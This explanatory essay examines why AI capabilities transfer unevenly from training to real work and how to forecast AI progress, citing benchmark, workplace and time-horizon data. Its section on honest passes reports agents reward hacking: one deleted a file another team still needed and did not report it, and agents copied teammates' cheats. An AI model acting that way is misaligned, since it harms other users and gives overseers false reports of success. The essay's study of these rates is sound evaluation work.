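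This makes the policy slower, since two careful pushes take longer than one well-judged push. Randomisation also covers only what the simulator includes. If the real table tilts and the simulated one can't, training on any range of frictions won't prepare the arm for the tilt. The method can also be expensive. According to Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's project to train a five-fingered robot hand this way took 16 people and 19 cameras.

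Lee explains why walking transfers from simulation to real robots more easily than using a hammer. A floor stays still whatever the robot does, so it is easy to simulate. A hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in the simulated forces can lead the robot to learn a grip that would fail with a real hammer. Most paid manual work involves objects that are at least as hard to simulate, such as ropes or half-full glasses.

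### Which kinds of work a model can practise

Lee argues that the same gap explains why AI has changed programming and mathematics far more than law, architecture or sales. A programming language has exact rules, so code that works in a training environment will usually work elsewhere. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, gives mathematics exact rules too. But almost every office job involves other people and the outside world, which nobody knows how to simulate well, so Lee doesn't expect the large disruption of other professions that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

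Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that for models to improve quickly at a task, developers must be able to repeat it in bulk as well as verify success easily. He considers this an underrated reason why models had improved so slowly at operating ordinary software and websites, where it is easy to check, for example, whether an ordered item arrived. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitations of popular sites, but this was slow manual work when Patel wrote. He expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies itself. He also accepts other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the roughly one million tokens that an hour of video takes up.

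The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), combines the two conditions. Karpathy says that to practise a task, a model needs an environment that it can restart, with room for many attempts and a way to reward the result. The table applies these conditions to a few kinds of work.

| Work | Can someone verify success? | Can a model practise in bulk? | What differs in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
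| Playing Go | Yes, at once | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Fixing a software bug | Mostly, with tests | Yes | Colleagues must be able to maintain the code |
| Ordering from an online shop | Yes | Only on a copy of the site | The live site changes |
| Hammering a nail | Yes | Only in simulation | Grip, friction and the nail |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No | Opponents and judges react |
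| Advising on strategy | Rarely | No | Nobody sees how the other options would have gone |

A clear result isn't enough to show what caused it. A lawyer learns whether they won a court case, but can't replay it a thousand times with one argument changed to find out what made the difference. Patel makes the same point about building a business or winning an election.

Lee's explanation accounts for models' abilities better than for their economic effects. Lee notes that even the software industry hasn't had the mass unemployment many expected, although programming supposedly has a very small gap. Either a programmer's job includes much more than code, or something other than ability is limiting the effect. Professional rules, legal liability and slow adoption could also limit AI's effect on law firms, however well it performed there.

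A model can also learn a skill without practising it in the form a job requires. AI companies are betting that training on enough simulated tasks will produce agents that learn quickly anywhere. Patel calls this an open question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, which Patel takes as a hint that transfer is limited. Patel asks why skill should carry over from simulated office tasks to running a company if it doesn't carry over fully from short tasks to long ones. The transfer experiments on small models partly support this doubt, but they used at most five environments.

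### Do skills without a checker lag behind?

Toby Ord thinks that skills whose results a program can't verify follow a lower curve than verifiable ones. If so, a forecaster who relied on a chart of progress in mathematics would expect too much of models in management or diplomacy. Even when a program can check the results, a model learns little from each attempt. When no program can, developers have to rely on human ratings, which are slow, or on another model's grades, which may be wrong.

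By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives approximate success rates for Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, by task difficulty.

| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
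|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

A success rate that starts near 100% has little room to rise, so the odds (successes per failure) make a fairer comparison. On trivial tasks the odds rose from under 4 to about 9. On open-ended tasks they rose from under 0.25 to about 3.2, a much larger proportional improvement. Open-ended tasks had lower success rates at both dates but were catching up.

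These figures don't test Ord's view well, because Anthropic uses "open-ended" to mean that a problem lacks a clear specification, and the result may still be easy to verify. In one of Anthropic's examples, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The engineer had given it little guidance, but the computer showed whether each attempt had worked.

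Another Claude model also judged the success of these sessions, partly by whether the user had needed to correct the agent. It could miss mistakes that the user also missed. Anthropic adds that changes in what people ask for can affect the rates in the short term.

Anthropic's study of research judgement comes closer to Ord's question. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. With 129 cases, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine points. Anthropic also chose moments where the researcher had done badly, so a score above 50%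 doesn't mean the model has better judgement overall.

Progress was much more dramatic on a task with a fixed measure of success. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. The two scales are too different to compare slopes directly, but Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, which is evidence against describing progress on every task with a single curve.

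Another Anthropic experiment shows a sim-to-real gap in research. A team of agents worked on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant performing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

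Anthropic's evidence is a good reason to expect further progress on loosely specified software work. It is much weaker evidence about skills outside software, and a claim about every capability a company can measure doesn't cover the rest. Results can differ even among measured capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four metrics and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train heavily on checkable problems.

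That fits Ord's view but doesn't establish it. A direct test would be to give the same legal or management tasks to several generations of models and have experts grade the work without knowing which model produced it. Researchers could then compare the improvement in grades with progress on verifiable tasks that started at a similar success rate.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some of the most detailed evidence from daily use. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. The figures below for two task lengths come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

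| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large improvements in seven months, but OpenAI warns that they don't isolate changes in ability, because its researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. They may give harder work to an agent as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its progress. They may also learn what it does well and stop giving it the tasks it fails, which would exaggerate its progress.

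The rates are also low compared with some benchmark results. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on tests by the evaluation organisation METR, whereas OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. The models, tasks and rules all differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the gap between tests and work, but it is a reason not to assume that a time horizon applies directly to one's own tasks.

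Results also varied greatly with the type of task. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models, so the average was a poor guide to either type.

The 25% figure counts against a simple version of Lee's argument, which would predict that writing code is the easy case. Serving code may be harder because it has to run fast on particular hardware and work with a company's other systems, and a training environment may not reproduce those conditions. The serving tasks may also have been longer. Whatever the reason, knowing that a job consists of programming isn't enough to predict success.

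An agent that often needs help can still be valuable. In a survey about hypothetical trade-offs, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure how much researchers value and use the agents, not how often the agents succeed alone. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

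### Were the passes honest?

A model cheats, or "reward hacks", when it passes the check without doing what the task was for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software components. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

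Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
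| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the difference between them and the worst is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

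Cheating rates also depend on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside a task's limits as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model that reads the records can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on unreliable judges by building known loopholes into programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

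Cheating can account for a large part of a published score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found an average pass rate of 41.5% on one cybersecurity benchmark, which fell to 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating.

Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% of those who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A company that plans to use teams of agents should therefore test them as teams and remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

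### A trial on one's own jobs

If a model passes 60% of its runs on a benchmark, and an audit finds that 8% of all runs were cheated passes, its success rate excluding cheated passes is 60 − 8 = 52%. If instead 8% of the passes were cheated, the correction is 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 points, leaving 55.2%. Runs in which the model cheated but still failed need no correction. A cheating rate from another benchmark, including Gray Swan's, can't replace an audit of this one.

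The 52% still applies only to the benchmark's tasks, so the next step is a trial on real ones. An employer could choose 50 recent jobs at random, so that no one can pick those that look suited to AI. For each job, someone should write down beforehand what would count as an acceptable result. The trial should use the harness the company plans to use, because harnesses can change scores greatly.

METR (2025) is a useful model for the grading. It hid the test cases from the agent, which made cheating much less likely. It then judged by hand whether each piece of code could go into the project without substantial extra work, and compared those judgements with the automatic test results. An employer can do the same with a report or a spreadsheet by asking whether a colleague would accept it.

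If the model succeeds on 25 of the 50 jobs, the estimate is 50%. The approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the success rate and n the number of jobs. With p = 0.5 and n = 50, it runs from about 36% to 64%. The trial is therefore consistent with both the reported 60% and the corrected 52%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 384 jobs.

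Comparing two models takes fewer jobs if both attempt the same ones. Suppose model A succeeds on 30 of the 50 and model B on 21. Their separate intervals overlap, but only the jobs where one model succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If A succeeds on 12 jobs that B fails, and B on only 3 that A fails, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time.

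Whether 50 jobs are enough depends on the decision. Suppose each job takes a person three hours and checking the model's work takes half an hour. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, the average saving is 3p − 0.5 hours per job, where p is the model's success rate. At a 50% success rate that is one hour, and even at 36% it is more than half an hour, so the employer doesn't need a more precise estimate to know that the model saves time. This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. If one job in ten contained an undetected error that wasted ten hours on top of the time needed to redo the work, the one-hour saving would be gone. The trial should therefore include a second, slower review of the results that passed the ordinary check.

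## Forecasting progress over months and years

A trial on recent jobs measures only the models available today. Someone signing a three-year contract or choosing a career also needs to know how good later models will be. Forecasts of this kind follow a quantity over calendar time, so the trend combines everything that changes from year to year, including methods, hardware, data and spending. A careful forecast has five steps:

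1. Choose a quantity that will mean the same at the end of the forecast as it did at the start.
2. Fit a trend to its past values.
3. Carry forward the uncertainty about both the present value and the rate of change.
4. Check how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.
5. Ask what could break the trend.

Benchmark scores are often a poor basis for forecasts because they have a maximum. For example, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months of 2026, leaving almost no further progress to forecast. Forecasters have found it more useful to track how much experience an agent needs and the length of the tasks it can complete.

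### The trend in sample efficiency

In 2021, Dorner measured how fast sample efficiency was improving. Dorner picked an older agent, such as DQN, and used published learning curves to find how many frames each later agent had needed to match its score.

Keeping the score fixed matters because the headline results mixed better methods with more play. After DQN appeared in 2015, the largest amount of play that any project used per Atari game rose from 200 million frames to 90 billion. The best median score on 57 games doubled about every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, but only about every 23 months when they had 200 million. Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples. (The paper converts 200 million frames to 38.6 hours of play, but at 60 frames a second it is 38.6 days. The paper's figure for 90 billion frames, 47.6 years, is correct.)

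A forecaster also has to decide how to treat periods without progress. Suppose the number of frames needed to match DQN falls from 100 million to 25 million in one year, and papers published after two and three years do not beat that record. A line fitted to the two records gives a doubling time for sample efficiency of 6 months. A line fitted to the best result to date at each of the four publications gives 20 months. Dorner used all the publications so that long periods of stagnation would count.

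By this method, sample efficiency in matching DQN's performance doubled every 11 months. For matching three stronger agents, the doubling times were 10, 15 and 18 months. The 18-month figure is the least reliable because the record it is based on changed only once in three years. On simulated control tasks, sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months when agents received body measurements and every 4 to 9 months when they received images.

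DQN used 200 million frames in February 2015. If efficiency doubles every D months, the number of frames needed m months later is

S = 200,000,000 / 2^(m/D).

| Doubling time | Frames needed in June 2023 | Frames needed in December 2026 | Play time in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 200,000 | 11,000 | 3 minutes |
| 11 months | 370,000 | 26,000 | 7 minutes |
| 15 months | 2 million | 280,000 | 1.3 hours |
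| 18 months | 4.3 million | 840,000 | 3.9 hours |

Only the 11-month row uses the trend for DQN itself. The other rows show how sensitive the forecast is to the rate. Over almost 12 years, using 18 months instead of 10 changes the number of frames needed 80-fold.

### Did the trend hold?

In 2023, BBF roughly matched DQN after training on 400,000 frames, close to the 370,000 that the 11-month trend predicts for the middle of that year. The last Atari record in Dorner's data dates from 2018, so the trend held for about five years beyond it.

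Some of this agreement may be luck. Dorner's trend covers 57 games, while BBF's developers designed it on 26, though it also roughly matched DQN on 29 others. Dorner compared medians, whereas BBF's best-known result is an interquartile mean. Atari 100k also gave researchers a stronger incentive to use few samples than the developers of older agents had. Dorner notes that retuning alone made one older agent, Rainbow, more than ten times as efficient when samples were scarce, but retuning can produce a gain like that only once.

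Progress seems to have slowed since 2023. Agents that don't search ahead are still about level with BBF on Atari 100k. Another three and a half years of progress at the same rate would have cut the frames needed by a factor of 14, so a new agent given BBF's full 400,000 frames should now be far ahead of it.

The exponential trend on control tasks could not continue indefinitely. Dorner points out that extending it for one walking task implies an agent would score 400 out of 1,000 points from a single sample within six and a half years. No agent could learn to walk consistently from one sample, so the trend must end before then, however well it fits past results.

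Expert opinion gives another check. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The median forecast for outscoring professional testers on every Atari game was about nine years, or 2025. Agents did it in 2020, using billions of frames of play.

The other milestone was to beat novices at half of the games after 20 minutes of play, which the median researcher expected in six to seven years. By 2023, EfficientZero and BBF had outscored the professional reference on about half of 26 games, but after nearly two hours of play. They had more time to play than the milestone allowed but a harder standard to beat, so these results don't show whether the forecast was right. The researchers were clearly too cautious about the milestone that developers could reach by simulating more play.

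### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

For language models, the most influential quantity is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task in a large set, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve such as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

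In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it would take

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings.

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the doublings would take nine to ten months in total, until around September 2027. If each takes seven months, they would take 18 months, until around May 2028.

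A doubling time of seven months is a reasonable alternative because it was the long-run rate until recently. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times for three periods. METR (2026) gives two more, which differ because METR revised its tasks in January.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Months from 27 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 18 |
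| 2024 | 185 days | 16 |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 12 |
| Since 2024, METR's original tasks | 109 days | 9 |
| Since 2024, METR's revised tasks | 89 days | 8 |

The current time horizon is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But people differ in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

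A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so allowing for it widens the forecast for a working month to 5–14 months at the fast rate and 10–27 months at the slow one. The full range runs from April 2027 to early 2029. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time itself could be wrong, and the range does not account for that.

Past expectations about the time horizon have been both too high and too low. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight hours by August 2025, but none came close. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that was too low. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours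 for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to Cotra's original median, but it doesn't prove the January forecast right. That forecast was about METR's old tasks, and METR had since added harder ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had also been very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

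### Does an hour keep its meaning?

The same proportional increase in time horizon can be easier at one length than at another, even though measuring in human hours seems to satisfy the requirement for a quantity with a fixed meaning. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

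A trend fitted to the years when models were crossing that easy stretch will overstate how fast they improve afterwards. This affects the recent doubling time less, since leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. But nobody yet knows whether difficulty rises steadily from 27 hours to 167 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

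METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR can't measure a horizon at 99% reliability, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. With k = 1 in the formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes. But METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects a similar trend at higher levels.

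Some tasks in the November update had no simple answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore can't be used to forecast performance on work that depends mainly on judgement.

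Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon greatly overstates what models can do at work. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on a general capabilities index and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimates are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, and the companies' researchers chose which tasks to give their agents.

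If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, practical work would follow the same trend five doublings later, a delay of 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam reports that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay.

OpenAI's success rates on research tasks of two to eight hours give a rough check. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would reach a working month in the spring of 2029 rather than in 2027. The March estimate is shorter than any task in the data, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, for someone planning to use agents in similar work, 2.2 hours is a more relevant starting point than 27 hours.

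### Forecasts that include a feedback loop

Extrapolating a simple trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. The most disputed forecasts concern what happens when AI does much of the research that improves AI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Dwarkesh Patel had earlier stressed how poorly models learn on the job, and he explains why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He also interviews Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Lambert expects fast but narrower progress in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026).

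| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human AI researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
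| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Lambert | AI automates pretraining research for the current class of models | Two to three years |

The dates in the table are for different milestones, so they do not directly contradict each other. Erdil's median of 2040 is compatible with a 20% chance of a much earlier breakthrough, and Lambert could still be right about pretraining research if either Patel or Erdil is right about everything else. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

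According to Erdil, the main disagreement is about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, companies' computing power stays fixed and their real data roughly fixed, but AI finds more efficient ways to use them. This produces better AI, and the cycle repeats many times. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

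The loop accelerates if each round takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, because AI speeds up the research, ten doublings take 19 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, because the remaining ideas are harder to find and experiments still have to share the same computers, ten doublings take 13 years. A forecaster who sees only the first doubling can't tell which case applies.

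### The evidence for acceleration

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, because 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 if speed-ups multiply. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the low and high ends of METR's range.

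Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Such a surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but the size of the change should depend on how reliable the new estimate is. Outsiders can't judge its reliability well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Patel describes the doubling as applying to well-scoped tasks, which may not represent the rest of the research.

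Lifland and colleagues also forecast when AI will be able to replace the best human researchers in several other ways. One method extended the trend in AI's research judgement, another used Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does, and a third used how much staff say AI speeds up their work. The central estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what companies and their staff report about themselves, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker support than it seems.

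The group has been open about its past errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. But by November the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow can therefore depend on the measure used.

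The group's forecast dates have also changed quickly. In one revision, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Forecasts that shift by more than a year within a few months should have wide error bars.

The group had previously based its main model on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* why they looked for alternatives. Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should speed up as models improve. Their preferred replacement measures how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work at u times their normal speed, the forecast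 extends the trend in u − 1, the extra speed that AI provides. This measure is closer to the outcome of interest, but engineers can easily misjudge how much faster they work.

### Is AI research more like mathematics or like management?

Patel changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high-school contests in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model, which it can test by experiment.

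In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls the view that current models can already do most office jobs "totally wrong" and still thinks that their limited ability to learn makes them less productive. The forecast depends on AI first automating a kind of research that suits it, then using that research to remove its other weaknesses.

METR's results support only part of this argument. Models are strong at coding and optimisation, which make up much of AI research, but they failed to design a useful evaluation, which is also part of that research. Experiments also produce clear results only if someone has chosen a good measure of success. If the measure is a benchmark that models can pass by cheating or by narrow training, faster experiments may optimise the wrong thing.

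Lambert makes a related distinction between engineering and research. Lambert thinks models will become superhuman at running large clusters of processors within a few years, because measures such as training speed and cost per answer are easy to check. That will make experiments much cheaper and could lower the price of AI almost exponentially. But Lambert doesn't expect it to make models "dramatically different in nature", and thinks they may not gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

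Some of these forecasts will be easy to score by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and can control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Success at games and laundry wouldn't settle their main disagreement, because ordinary progress could also produce that success. To test the feedback loop, an evaluator would need to measure whether research keeps accelerating after subtracting the effect of new hardware, and companies would need to let the evaluator publish the evidence.
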